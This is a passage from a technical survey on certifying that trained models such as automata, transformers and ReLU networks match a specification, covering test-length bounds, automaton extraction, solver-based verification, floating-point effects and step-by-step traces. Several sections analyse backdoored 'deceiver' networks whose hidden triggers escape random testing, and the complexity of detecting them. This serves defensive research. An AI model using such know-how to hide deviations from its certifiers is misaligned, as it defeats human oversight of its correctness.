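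If the equation has no solution, this program rejects every string. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient test length, running the program on all strings up to that length would reveal whether the equation has a solution. Matiyasevich's result rules this out.

For any program size, some test input length is sufficient, because there are only finitely many programs of that size. But no computable function of program size gives an upper bound on the required length for every size, so a certifier can't know in general when to stop testing.

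### The effect of finite precision

C-RASP programs recognise the same sets of strings as Transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere except in attention, where the number grows logarithmically with the input length. Real hardware rounds numbers inside attention too. Yang and colleagues show that Transformers with fixed precision throughout correspond to the *positive fragment* of C-RASP, which allows no subtraction and whose programs can in effect count only up to some threshold.

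For this fragment, we can calculate a sufficient length, which grows exponentially with the size of the program. This can't be improved in general. For example, a program that accepts only the string of one billion a's needs 30 bits to store that number, and it differs from a program that rejects everything only on that string. Unlike the combination lock, where the fault is hard to find among many strings of moderate length, this program is hard to test because the string is so long. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a small number of well-chosen long strings might be enough.

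They also suggest that the need for very long strings is one reason why trained Transformers stop working on long inputs. In experiments they cite, models generalised from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, before their performance declined. The theorems do not establish this explanation, because they concern the hardest pairs of functions in a class, and a model may fail on long inputs because of its training.

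### Bounds for restricted Transformers

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, had already found test-input lengths that suffice for some one- and two-layer Transformers. For any long string, they construct a shorter one on which each of the two models being compared gives nearly the same output as on the long string. So if the models agree on all short strings, they must nearly agree on the long one.

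Their result for one layer with finite precision assumes that the model's position signals repeat with a fixed period Δ and that only the last τ positions receive special treatment. If two such models differ by at most ε on all strings up to length N, they differ by at most a constant times ε on every string. Apart from a constant factor, it is enough for N to be the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε².

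Here p is the number of bits of precision, s is the size of the alphabet and L reflects the size of the weights. The margin γ is the smallest difference between any two unequal attention scores. With 16 bits and a margin of 1, the first expression is 65,536. With a margin of 0.5, it is 4.3 billion. A certifier would therefore need to know a good deal about the candidate's weights to work out how long the test inputs must be.

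The guarantee covers the numerical outputs only approximately, so if a model answers "yes" when its score is above zero, a small difference can still change the answer when the score is close to zero. The result for two layers does not contradict the impossibility proof. Yang and colleagues point out that the result requires the model's output to change gradually with its internal values, which seems to prevent the model from carrying out the exact comparisons in C-RASP.

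*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves an exact result for transformers with any number of layers, fixed precision throughout and no position signals. If two such transformers agree on all strings up to a length C, they agree on all strings. The proof translates the difference between them into an automaton that can never return to a state it has left, so a string can lead it through only a limited number of different states. If any string leads to the state that stands for disagreement, then some string no longer than the automaton's longest chain of states also leads there.

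They calculate two values that are both large enough for C, so a certifier can use the smaller. One is the binomial coefficient "rL + s choose s", where L is now the number of layers in the larger model and r is a constant that depends on the number format. If rL is 100, this gives 5,151 for an alphabet of 2 symbols, 4.7 × 10^13 for 10 symbols and about 10^312 for a vocabulary of 50,000. The other does not depend on the alphabet but grows exponentially with the width of each attention head. For heads with 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, it contains the factor 65,536^65, or about 10^313. The theorem may be useful for small models with small alphabets, but gives no feasible test for models the size of today's language models.

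Henry and colleagues also consider a certifier that tests random strings instead of all strings and accepts a small average error. In their bound, the number of samples is inversely proportional to the probability that a random string of length K contains at least C informative steps, where each step is informative with probability 1/s. With two symbols (s = 2) and C = 20, the bound requires about a million times as many samples at K = 20 as it does for very long strings. At K = 40, it requires only about 1.8 times as many. Below K = 20, it gives no guarantee, however many strings the certifier tests.

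### Machines with unlimited memory

A limit on the number of states is useful only if the states are the machine's whole memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies *grid agents*, which are finite automata that move around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, much as a person does long addition on squared paper. Because the grid gives them unlimited memory, these agents can carry out any computation.

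Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take complete descriptions of two grid agents and return a length L such that agreement on inputs up to length L guarantees agreement on all inputs. Two agents agree if they read, write and move in the same way at every step. A certifier therefore has no general rule for how long the test inputs must be, even if it knows the candidate's entire program and sees everything the candidate does.

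The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. In one version, an agent simulates the program for as many steps as its input has symbols, and writes a mark if the program has stopped by then. A second agent does the same but never writes the mark. The two agents differ on some input if and only if the program eventually stops. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient L for every such pair, testing the agents on all inputs up to that length would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

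A wrong agent need not be much larger than the correct one. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues construct a 14-state agent that behaves like the correct 11-state agent on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. One can still prove particular agents correct by analysing their rules, as Papazov and colleagues do for several they trained on traces.

### Where a limit could come from

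In every positive result here, the certifier knows something about the candidate's complexity before testing, such as its number of states or its layers and precision. The tests cannot establish this, because a more complex candidate can pass all of them and still be wrong.

For a neural network, a correct upper limit on the number of states is often easy to state but far too large to use. A recurrent network, which carries a fixed set of numbers from one symbol to the next, is a finite automaton if those numbers have finite precision. With 100 numbers of 16 bits each, it has at most 2^1600 states. It may behave like a much smaller automaton, and researchers have methods for extracting one, but even if a small automaton matches the network on every test so far, the network's behavior may require more states.

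If the tester doesn't know a limit on the number of states, Peled and colleagues suggest allowing for more and more states until time runs out, then reporting that the machine is either correct or larger than a certain size. In the example with remainders and two symbols, a candidate that passes the roughly 25 million tests for k = 20 is either right on every string or has at least 24 states. That would be strong evidence that a small hand-written controller is correct, but almost no evidence that a network is correct if it could have 2^1600 states.

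## Searching a neural network for counterexamples

A recurrent network with 2^1600 possible internal states may behave like an automaton with three states, but a certifier that can only run the network cannot feasibly establish this. A certifier with access to the hidden states or the weights can extract a small automaton from the network, use a constraint solver to search for a counterexample, or use the network's structure to check every case.

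### Extracting an automaton

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use a trained recurrent network as the teacher for the L* algorithm. They answer a membership query by running the network on the string. To answer an equivalence query, they build a second, rougher automaton from the network's hidden states, the sets of numbers it carries from one symbol to the next. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of the automaton. To find the transitions from a region, they take one hidden state in it, feed the network each possible next symbol, and note which region each result falls in.

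L*'s hypothesis and this map of regions both describe the network, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. The method follows the same strings through both until it finds a conflict, then runs the network on the strings involved. If the hypothesis is wrong, L* gets a counterexample. If only the map is wrong, the method splits a region and resumes exploring.

Suppose a network has correctly learned to accept strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three. As before, L*'s first hypothesis has two states and accepts only strings with no 1s.

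1. At first, all hidden states belong to one region. The empty string and the string 1 therefore end in the same region, although the hypothesis puts them in different states.
2. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, as the hypothesis predicts, so the map is too coarse. The method fits a small classifier that separates the two hidden states and splits the region along its boundary.
3. If 11 now falls in a region of its own, the method continues from there to 111. The network accepts 111 and the hypothesis rejects it, so L* receives it as a counterexample.
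4. L* produces a hypothesis with three states. When the map and the hypothesis no longer conflict, the method answers "yes".

The third step goes wrong if the split leaves 1 and 11 in the same region. The method explores each region from only one hidden state, so it never looks beyond 11, finds no conflict and accepts the wrong hypothesis. Every counterexample the method returns is genuine, but accepting a hypothesis does not prove it correct.

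To make early mistakes less likely, Weiss and colleagues start with a much finer split, cutting the space along about ten dimensions, which can create 1,024 regions. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) measure the combined effect of this split and a check of 100 random strings before each "yes". They trained networks with a hidden size of 500 on random ten-state automata with three input symbols. With both precautions, the extracted automata matched the networks on essentially all test strings. Without them, the method accepted automata that averaged 1.7 states and agreed with the networks only about 55% of the time.

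The precautions do not remove the problem entirely. In one of the 54 extractions from random languages in the 2018 paper, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network that had learned a five-state language. In 36 of the 54, it recovered exactly the language the network was supposed to learn.

### Errors behind a perfect test score

The method is more dependable when it finds a fault. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to recognise simple email addresses. It correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. The extraction then showed that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Each counterexample took less than four seconds to find. Random search ran for 400 seconds and found only a valid address that Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start.

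Random search does badly here because almost every random string is obviously not an email address, and the network correctly rejects it. With an alphabet of 38 symbols, only one random string in 2.1 million ends in ".net". The map of hidden states guides the search towards strings that the network treats differently from each other, however rare they are.

The same thing happened with balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. Searching the hidden states of a network with perfect accuracy on about 44,600 training strings produced ten counterexamples, each in at most 10.7 seconds. Most of them extended the hypothesis to one more level of nesting, and the ninth was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Random search found two counterexamples in 400 seconds, the second after 32.6 seconds, and neither was a string that the network misclassified. The hidden states help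 most when informative strings are rare. For seven small languages often used as benchmarks, Weiss and colleagues found that random search also recovered the right automata.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small, and transformers do not have a hidden state of fixed size, so the map of regions cannot be applied to them directly. The results still show that a network can classify thousands of test strings perfectly and yet have errors that are easy to find by inspecting its internal state.

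They also show a weakness of extraction. When a network has learned the wrong rule, the automaton that describes it can be enormous. For the email network, L* had reached 134 states after 178 seconds, and its hypothesis was hardly better than guessing on the training strings. The next revision ran out of time. A certifier can tolerate this, since one error is enough to reject the network, but a developer who wants to know what rule the network learned gets only a handful of examples.

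### Learning only the violations

If the certifier cannot see the hidden states, it has to use random strings. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this without modelling the whole network. Suppose a property specifies which strings the network may accept. In black-box checking, a violation found in the automaton learned from the network may not occur in the network itself. Mayr and colleagues instead apply L* to the set of *violations*, the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids. To test whether a string is in this set, they run the network on it and check the property.

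If the learned automaton accepts any string, the network certainly violates the property, and L*'s table contains an example. If the automaton accepts nothing, then with confidence 1 − δ, a string drawn from the sampling distribution has at most probability ε of being a violation. The property can be anything that gives a yes or no for each string, including another network. A certifier with a complete specification can apply L* to the set of strings on which the candidate and target disagree.

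For a hidden deviation, though, this is no better than an ordinary random test. L* begins by trying the empty string and the single symbols. If none of them is a violation, its first hypothesis is that there are no violations. L* then tests this hypothesis on a random sample. With ε = 0.00005 and δ = 0.005, the first sample has about 120,000 strings, and a fault that affects one string in ten million would go undetected with a probability of 98.8%. The learning becomes useful after the sample has hit a violation, because L* can then describe what the faulty strings have in common.

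Mayr and colleagues also extracted whole automata from a network trained on a simple bracket language. With the same ε and δ, extraction took only ten seconds on average, with about 203,000 strings per test.

### Writing the search as constraints

Someone with the weights can describe the network's entire calculation as a set of constraints and have a solver look for an input that meets them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) formulates this as finding an input in the permitted domain for which every layer computes what its weights prescribe and the output breaks the specification. For an equivalence query, the last condition is that the network's output differs from the target's, so the target must also be in a form the solver can handle. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network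 is correct on the whole domain.

Most of this work concerns networks of *ReLU* units, which compute a weighted sum s and output s if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit is linear as long as its sum stays on one side of zero. A unit is *unstable* if its sum is positive for some inputs in the domain and negative for others. Once the side is fixed for every unit, the problem is linear and easy to solve. But K unstable units have up to 2^K combinations of sides, or about 10^30 for 100 units.

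Solvers avoid trying them all by first relaxing the problem. If the sum s of an unstable unit lies between l and u, its output z must satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). These conditions define a triangle that contains every output the unit can produce and some it can't. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. If it has one, the solver picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 0. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

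For example, a two-unit network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) exactly matches the target f*(x) = x for x between −1 and 1. Both units are unstable. At x = 0, the relaxation lets the first unit output anything from 0 to 0.5, so it cannot rule out a network output of 0.5 where the target is 0. The solver therefore considers two cases. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the network outputs x. If x < 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the network again outputs x. These cases cover the domain, so the proof is complete. If the second unit had a weight of −0.9 instead of −1, the network would output 0.9x for x < 0, and the solver could return x = −1 as a counterexample.

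A certifier can check a solver's finding that no counterexample exists without trusting the solver. If the linear constraints in a branch contradict each other, they can be scaled by non-negative multipliers and added to produce an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. Anyone given the multipliers can check this with exact arithmetic. Gokavarapu describes a verifier that records the multipliers for every branch and combines them into a proof for the whole domain. The paper includes a plan for experiments and proofs that the design is sound. Such a record would answer the earlier objection to equivalence oracles that a "no" is easy to check but a "yes" requires trust.

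Current verifiers mostly answer narrower questions than whether a network is right on every input. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 problems about networks that classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). A typical problem is to determine whether any slight change to the pixels of one given image can change the network's answer. A proof that no such change exists covers only images very close to the given one. A verifier cannot check whether such a network is right on all images, because there is no formal specification of what, for example, a handwritten 7 looks like.

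These proofs require searching far fewer than 2^K subproblems. For αβ-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, Ren and colleagues report tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 subproblems across their five networks. They observed that fixing more units almost always brings a branch closer to a proof, so a verifier can fix several at once and backtrack if it has fixed too many. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% compared with existing tools, and by 44.7% in the best case.

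### Networks with only two values

The constraints become simpler if a network's weights and internal signals can only be −1 or 1. Each unit of a *binarized* network counts how many inputs match its weights and fires if the count is high enough. A logical formula can express this rule exactly, without rounding errors, and a satisfiability (SAT) solver can check whether any choice of true and false values makes the formula true. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* presents a SAT solver that handles these counting conditions directly, and argues that binarized networks are much faster to verify than networks with real-valued weights.

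A SAT solver can also serve as the equivalence oracle for an Angluin-style learner, a combination first used in 2019. The learner's hypothesis is a decision diagram, which tests the input bits in a fixed order and branches on each value. The solver looks for an input in a chosen region on which the diagram and the binarized network differ. If it finds one, the learner corrects the diagram. If it proves that none exists, the diagram describes the network exactly in that region. The equivalence check that Weiss and colleagues base on a map of hidden states does not provide such a proof.

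With the finished diagram, the certifier can count the inputs that violate a specification, compute how likely a violation is, and find which bits the violations share, none of which is possible from a single counterexample. If a deviation is confined to a trigger block, the shared bits are the trigger. However, the diagram may become exponentially large, and experiments with this method used networks for handwritten digits on restricted regions.

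### From counterexamples to repairs

A developer who gets a counterexample can add it to the training data, retrain the network and run the solver again. If this loop ends with a proof, the developer knows more than after a clean round of random tests, but retraining may keep introducing new deviations.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives an example where the loop is a sensible choice. Regulators may require that a credit-risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Proving this for an arbitrary trained network can take exponential time, so developers either choose an architecture that guarantees it or use counterexamples to correct violations during training.

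Solvers are far better suited to finding an error in a network than to finding weights that remove it. Wurm explains that when the weights are fixed, each unit multiplies unknown signals by known constants, so the constraints stay linear apart from the choice of sides. To search for a repair, the solver must treat the weights as unknowns too, and the constraints then multiply one unknown by another. Wurm proves that it is then hard even to decide whether weights within some very small ranges can produce a given output. This holds for networks without ReLU units, for which the ordinary verification questions are easy.

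### Checking every case

Some networks have so much structure that a certifier can cover all inputs without a general-purpose search. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) certifies networks that a language model built without data or training. The model read a plain-language description of the task and wrote a short program that sets every weight. Of 15 such networks, 12 are provably exact on a stated domain, one of them after a single constant was corrected. A thirteenth computes income tax to within $1.90, and the other two perform tasks that have no exact right answer. The table shows nine of the exact networks.

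| Task | Non-zero weights | Certified domain | How the check covers it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic and logic | 626 | 327,680 inputs | runs them all | 4.5 s |
| Day of the week | 4,105 | all dates from 1600 to 2399 | runs them all | 8 s |
| Roman numerals | 98 | 1 to 3,999 | runs them all | 0.2 s |
| Network routing | 226 | 2^32 addresses | runs 2^20 patterns | 23 s |
| Card-number checksum | 21,360 | 10^16 digit strings | follows 145 states | 0.1 s |
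| Sudoku validity | 2,674 | 9^81 filled grids | checks the pattern of weights | under 1 s |
| Check in chess | 2,337 | boards meeting basic rules | solver, one proof per king square | 63 s |
| Finding genes | 587 | DNA strings of any length | follows 3 states | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | 11 | graphs of any size, distances up to 4,096 | checks one update rule | 2 s |

The card-number checksum shows how a certifier can cover 10^16 inputs in a tenth of a second. The rule doubles every second digit, adds the digits of the results, and accepts if the total is divisible by ten. Each of the 16 positions contributes between 0 and 9, so the total is between 0 and 144. The hidden units of the written network depend on the digits only through such a total. The certifier can therefore go through the positions one at a time, track the totals possible so far, and check the network's answer for each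 of the 145 final values.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues can certify the gene finder for strings of every length without assuming a limit on its number of states, because they have its weights. They start from the initial state, follow every possible input, and find that the network reaches only three states. Checking all the transitions between these states is then enough to certify the network.

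For shortest paths, the same small update runs at every point of the graph in every round. Each point stores 4,096 minus the shortest distance found so far. An update compares this number with each neighbour's number minus the length of the connecting edge, and keeps the largest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues check the update for all 17 million pairs of whole numbers that can occur. If the update is always right, then by induction any number of updates on any graph is right too, as long as the numbers stay within the range that can be stored.

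The network can't represent distances above 4,096, because the number it stores can't fall below 0. It answers 4,096 for every longer distance. It had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but with edges of length at most 5, no shortest path in such a graph is longer than 995, so none of those tests could have revealed the fault. According to the proof, the first wrong answer on a chain of edges of length 5 would come at the 820th edge, and it did.

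Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared their certificates with random testing on networks in which they had deliberately altered a single weight. The change made the network inexact in 567 cases. The certificates identified all 567, while tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42, or 7.4%.

### What floating-point arithmetic changes

These proofs have to cover the arithmetic that the computer performs. A common number format, float32, stores 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. A program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 twice gets 16,777,216, because each sum rounds back down, but one that adds the two ones first gets 16,777,218. Different hardware may add numbers in different orders, so a network that meets its specification on every input on the certifier's machine could violate it on some inputs on another machine.

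The same problem affects solvers that reason about idealised real numbers. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* states that exact verifiers for real-valued networks do not guarantee correctness because of floating-point error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work showing that such errors can fool a verifier.

They deal with this by proving that no rounding occurs in most of their networks. Suppose all the weights and signals in a layer are whole multiples of a small unit, such as 1/16. For each sum, add up the absolute values of the terms, measured in that unit. If the result never exceeds 2^24, every intermediate total is an exact float32 number, whatever the order of addition. A single run over all inputs is then a proof for every order. Among the networks with a fixed domain that rely on this argument, the largest such total is about 2.1 million, an eighth of the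 limit.

The Roman numeral network uses weights like 0.01, which have no exact binary form, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the error instead. The error is at most 0.0088, and it would have to reach 0.5 to change the rounded answer.

Both arguments assume standard rounding and at least float32 precision. In a 16-bit format, which many accelerators use for speed, the shortest-path network is wrong after the first edge because the format cannot represent 4,096 − 5 = 4,091. A certificate therefore applies to a network only under specified rounding and precision.

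### How far this extends to trained networks

Certifying these networks takes little computation because of how they were built. Their weights are mostly small whole numbers or short binary fractions, few units matter for any one decision, and the layout follows the logic of the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 new specifications, and 25 of the first attempts were provably exact. The other five were tax schedules with measured errors of at most 11 cents. However, they did not certify any transformers, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a stand-alone rule.

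Training does not reliably produce this kind of structure. A version of the Sudoku network trained from examples scored 100% on every kind of grid tested, but the certificate covers only the written version, because the proof depends on that version's regular pattern of weights. The trained version may be just as correct, but proving it would require a different argument.

### Why the general problem is hard

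No known method always decides equivalence quickly for ReLU networks in general, and there is strong reason to think that none exists. In a short proof, Wurm turns any satisfiability problem into a question about networks. The proof starts with a formula of m clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

1. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A few ReLU units turn each input into two signals between 0 and 1. One indicates that the variable is true, the other that it is false.
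2. For each clause, the network adds the three matching signals and caps the sum at 1. The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails.
3. The network adds up the clauses. On inputs of 0 and 1, this gives the number of clauses that hold.
4. A last ReLU unit subtracts m − 1. Its output is 1 if all m clauses hold and 0 if at least one fails.

Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 does not change this. Wurm shows that rounding each variable of such an input to true or false never lowers the total. So if no assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 0 everywhere and is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs 1 on some input, so the two networks differ.

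With 100 variables and 400 clauses, this network has only 1,202 units, but the variables have about 10^30 possible assignments. A method that always decided equivalence quickly would solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and so prove that P = NP.

Equivalence is also no harder than this. If two ReLU networks differ, there is a short proof that they do. The proof lists whether each unit is above or below zero, and a linear calculation then confirms that some input with that pattern gives different outputs. Problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof form the class co-NP. Equivalence of ReLU networks is *co-NP-complete*, meaning that it belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it. But Wurm cites a proof that verification becomes PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder still, when networks use finite-precision numbers and specifications concern individual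 bits.

If exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, the network is a deceiver for the target "always 0", because that assignment is the only input of 0s and 1s on which it errs. Finding the error requires solving the formula, even for someone who can see all the weights.

The deceivers of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis are much easier to expose once the weights are available. Each deceiver's extra gate reads the trigger bits directly, so the gate's weights reveal the trigger pattern. A certifier can go through the gates that read input bits, work out which inputs make each one fire, and test ten of those inputs at random. Since a deceiver errs on at least half of its trigger block, ten tests expose it with a probability of at least 99.9%. The bound on labelled examples is exponential because the certifier can't see the weights. Equivalence is hard for a different reason, which is how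 much computation the weights can encode.

### Detecting a trigger without a specification

A buyer may have no specification for a model and may want to know only whether it contains a trigger. Wurm defines a trigger as a pattern for a fixed part of the input such that every input containing it gets the same chosen answer. If the pattern's values come from a finite list, deciding whether a trigger exists is *Σ2-complete*. Σ2 is the class one level above NP and co-NP, and it contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all replies, some condition holds?"

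A verifier can check one candidate pattern at a time by deciding whether every input with that pattern gets the chosen answer, but there may be exponentially many patterns to try. Wurm's result implies that polynomially many verifier calls cannot replace this search over patterns unless widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong. Practical detectors search for likely patterns and then test them.

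A certifier with a specification has an easier task, because it can reject the model after finding a single input with the wrong answer. It does not have to show that a pattern controls the answer on all inputs, so knowing the target turns a Σ2 question into a co-NP question.

Wurm also warns that methods that search for triggers by making small, continuous changes to a pattern can report a trigger in a clean network. In the network built from a formula, an input of ½ makes both "a is true" and "a is false" inactive. An actual trigger, made of 0s and 1s, cannot do this, but a continuous search can settle there. Wurm suggests this may be one reason such detectors sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It is an open question whether detection is equally hard when the pattern can take any real values.

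### Why many searches still succeed

Completeness results describe the hardest networks of each size, and a particular network may be much easier to check. When the inputs vary only slightly around one image, many units stay on the same side of zero, so the solver has few left to split. The written networks have 3 or 145 reachable states. In both examples, the computation needed to check a network depends on how many distinct cases it has, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs or possible activation patterns.

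Exact verification can be hard even when the weights are not contrived. Wurm cites a result about networks whose weights and biases all receive a small random disturbance before verification. Under a standard assumption about complexity, no exact verifier for these networks runs in polynomial time on average. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deviations also escape every efficient search.

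Nobody can reliably predict whether a trained network will be easy to verify. A certifier usually finds out by running the solver with a time limit, so the verdict can be "accept", "reject" or "timed out". After a timeout, the network may be correct but hard to analyse, or it may contain a deviation that the solver has not found.

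## What intermediate traces add

A solver runs out of time when it must consider too many versions of a whole calculation. A trace divides the calculation into steps, and a certifier that can check the steps separately may have far fewer cases to consider. The reduction depends on what the trace shows and what the certifier already knows about the candidate.

### Eight checks for an adder of any length

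Binary addition on paper goes from right to left. Each position takes two digits and the carry from the previous position, and produces a sum digit and a new carry. Two digits and a carry can combine in only eight ways.

Suppose the certifier knows that a candidate adds like this, starting with a carry of 0 and using the same rule at every position. The rule is then a table with eight entries, and one well-chosen addition uses all of them. This is the trace of 108 + 90 = 198:

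| Position from the right | Digits | Carry in | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all eight rows are right, the candidate adds numbers of every length correctly, because the first carry is 0 and a correct carry into any position produces a correct sum digit and carry out. The decimal version has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases.

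Assuming that the same rule applies everywhere removes the exponential cost. The trace then only reduces the number of queries from eight to one. A certifier that sees only the final sums can use eight short additions. The four sums of one-bit numbers show what the rule does with a carry of 0, because the final carry appears as the leading digit. Adding 1 or 3 to 1 or 3, written with two bits each, produces a carry into the second position and shows the other four cases.

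If every position may have its own eight-entry table, the certifier has to check each position separately. Since the first carry is always 0, that takes 8n − 4 checks for n-bit numbers, or 508 for 64 bits. But if the rule at some position can depend on all the digits of both numbers, it no longer has a small number of cases, and a deviation can depend on any pattern in the input.

### When the trace matches as well

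Suppose H contains 2^t deceivers, each with its own trigger block, and each matches the target's answer and trace outside its block. Each query exposes at most one deceiver, even with the full trace, so the certifier needs 2^t queries, as it did without traces. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove their bound for answers alone, but their counting argument also applies to traces whenever such deceivers exist.

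Whether a trace shows signs of a hidden deviation depends on what it records. Suppose a circuit checks proposed sums but accepts any sum when the first number is 37. If the trace lists the output of every gate, the certifier sees a third gate that returns 0 on every test. This is suspicious, because a correct circuit needs only two gates. But the trace doesn't show which input would make the third gate return 1, and a correct circuit may also contain an idle gate. If the trace lists only the first two gates, it shows no sign of the deviation.

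Traces help much more when the fault is in a step they show. Consider a recognizer that checks sums of 32-bit numbers but never carries. Its verdict is wrong on at most one random input in 4.3 billion, because nearly every proposed sum is wrong and it rejects nearly everything. Finding the fault from random verdicts would therefore take billions of queries. But the trace shows a missing carry whenever both numbers have a 1 in the same position, which happens for 99.99% of random pairs, so a single random trace will almost certainly expose the fault.

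The combination lock shows how much a complete trace can help. A tester who sees only whether the lock still responds may need 100 million keystrokes to find an eight-digit combination on a ten-key pad. If a display showed the lock's internal state after every keystroke, the tester could find the digits one at a time, re-entering the known ones before each guess. That takes at most 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 360 keystrokes.

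The display helps because the lock's next response depends only on the displayed state and the key pressed. In general, step-by-step certification works only if the trace shows everything the next step depends on, and if this information has few enough possible values to check them all.

Relying on traces also requires the certifier to know what a correct trace looks like, so the trusted oracle has to supply a method as well as answers. A candidate that adds correctly but by a different method would fail a comparison of traces.

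### What a learner can infer from traces

In 1967, E. Mark Gold introduced a model in which a learner receives examples of an unknown function, in an order that eventually covers every input, and names a hypothesis after each one. The learner identifies the function *in the limit* if it settles permanently on the right function after finitely many mistakes. Gold proved that no algorithm can do this for all computable functions if it sees only inputs and outputs, without traces.

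For any proposed learner, an opponent can construct a computable function on which the learner never stops making mistakes. The opponent answers 0 on one input after another until the learner's hypothesis predicts 0 for the next input, then answers 1 instead. The learner must eventually predict 0, because the examples so far also fit a computable function that returns 0 from then on, and it must be able to learn that function too. The opponent repeats this process forever. The resulting function is computable because a program can run the learner and apply the same rule to generate each answer.

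*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) studies what extra information removes this barrier. A rough upper limit on each example's computation time is enough, and an observer could get one from a clock. The learner lists all Turing machines in order of size, runs each on the examples for a limited time, and picks the first that answers correctly in time. Without a time limit, it could not tell a slow machine from one that never stops.

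Papazov and Flammarion also consider traces of actions, in which the learner sees the symbol the machine reads, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves at each step, but not its internal state. They prove that a learner can identify every computable function in the limit from such traces. The hidden part of a Turing machine is a finite automaton that turns the sequence of symbols read into a sequence of actions, so the learner can go through all finite automata in order and choose the first that fits the traces. This search takes more than exponential time in the number of states.

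Identification in the limit is still far from certification. The learner eventually settles on the right function, but nobody can tell when, because the next trace may always refute the current hypothesis. A certifier would need something like a *characteristic set*, a set of inputs whose traces are enough for the learner to return the right function, whatever else it sees. Papazov and Flammarion show that no algorithm can compute such sets from descriptions of the machines. No computable function of the machine, and so no polynomial in its size, bounds the total length of the examples and traces in these sets. The proof uses pairs of machines that behave identically until some simulated program halts, like the halting argument about test lengths for grid agents.

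Ordinary finite automata have characteristic sets of polynomial size because a tester can feed them any string. But a Turing machine's own movements determine which symbol it reads next, so a tester can't make an arbitrary state read an arbitrary symbol.

The negative result concerns the total length of the traces, which may be too strict a measure. In each hard pair, a single input distinguishes the machines if it is long enough for the simulated program to stop. Papazov and Flammarion therefore suggest counting traces instead of symbols, and leave open whether an efficient learner could succeed with polynomially many traces of any length.

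How much a learner gains from traces also depends on the machine that produces them. For every function that is computable on all inputs, Papazov and Flammarion construct a machine with extra symbols. A simple method that repeatedly merges the most similar-looking states learns the function from a polynomial number of that machine's traces.

### Recursion and finite verification sets

Researchers had already used traces to certify trained networks. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015, is a recurrent network that runs small programs. At each step, the network receives a local part of its environment, the name of the current program and its arguments. It then calls another program or returns to the program that called the current one. The training traces include every call and return.

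Cai, Shin and Song (2017) added recursion. As Papazov and colleagues explain, each call starts the network with a fresh memory. If the task has a suitable recursive structure, each program can then face only finitely many situations, which either end the recursion or reduce the problem to a smaller one. A certifier can run the network on all of them and prove the rest by induction, as with the eight-case adder. Cai, Shin and Song trained on 200 traces of additions with at most three digits and tested on additions of up to 5,000 digits. They proved that the networks were correct on all inputs for addition and several sorting tasks.

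The proof is possible because each call starts with fresh memory, so an earlier call can affect a later one only through the network's inputs. But somebody has to divide the task into suitable programs beforehand and label every call in the traces, which is already much of the work of writing the algorithm.

### Learning from actions alone

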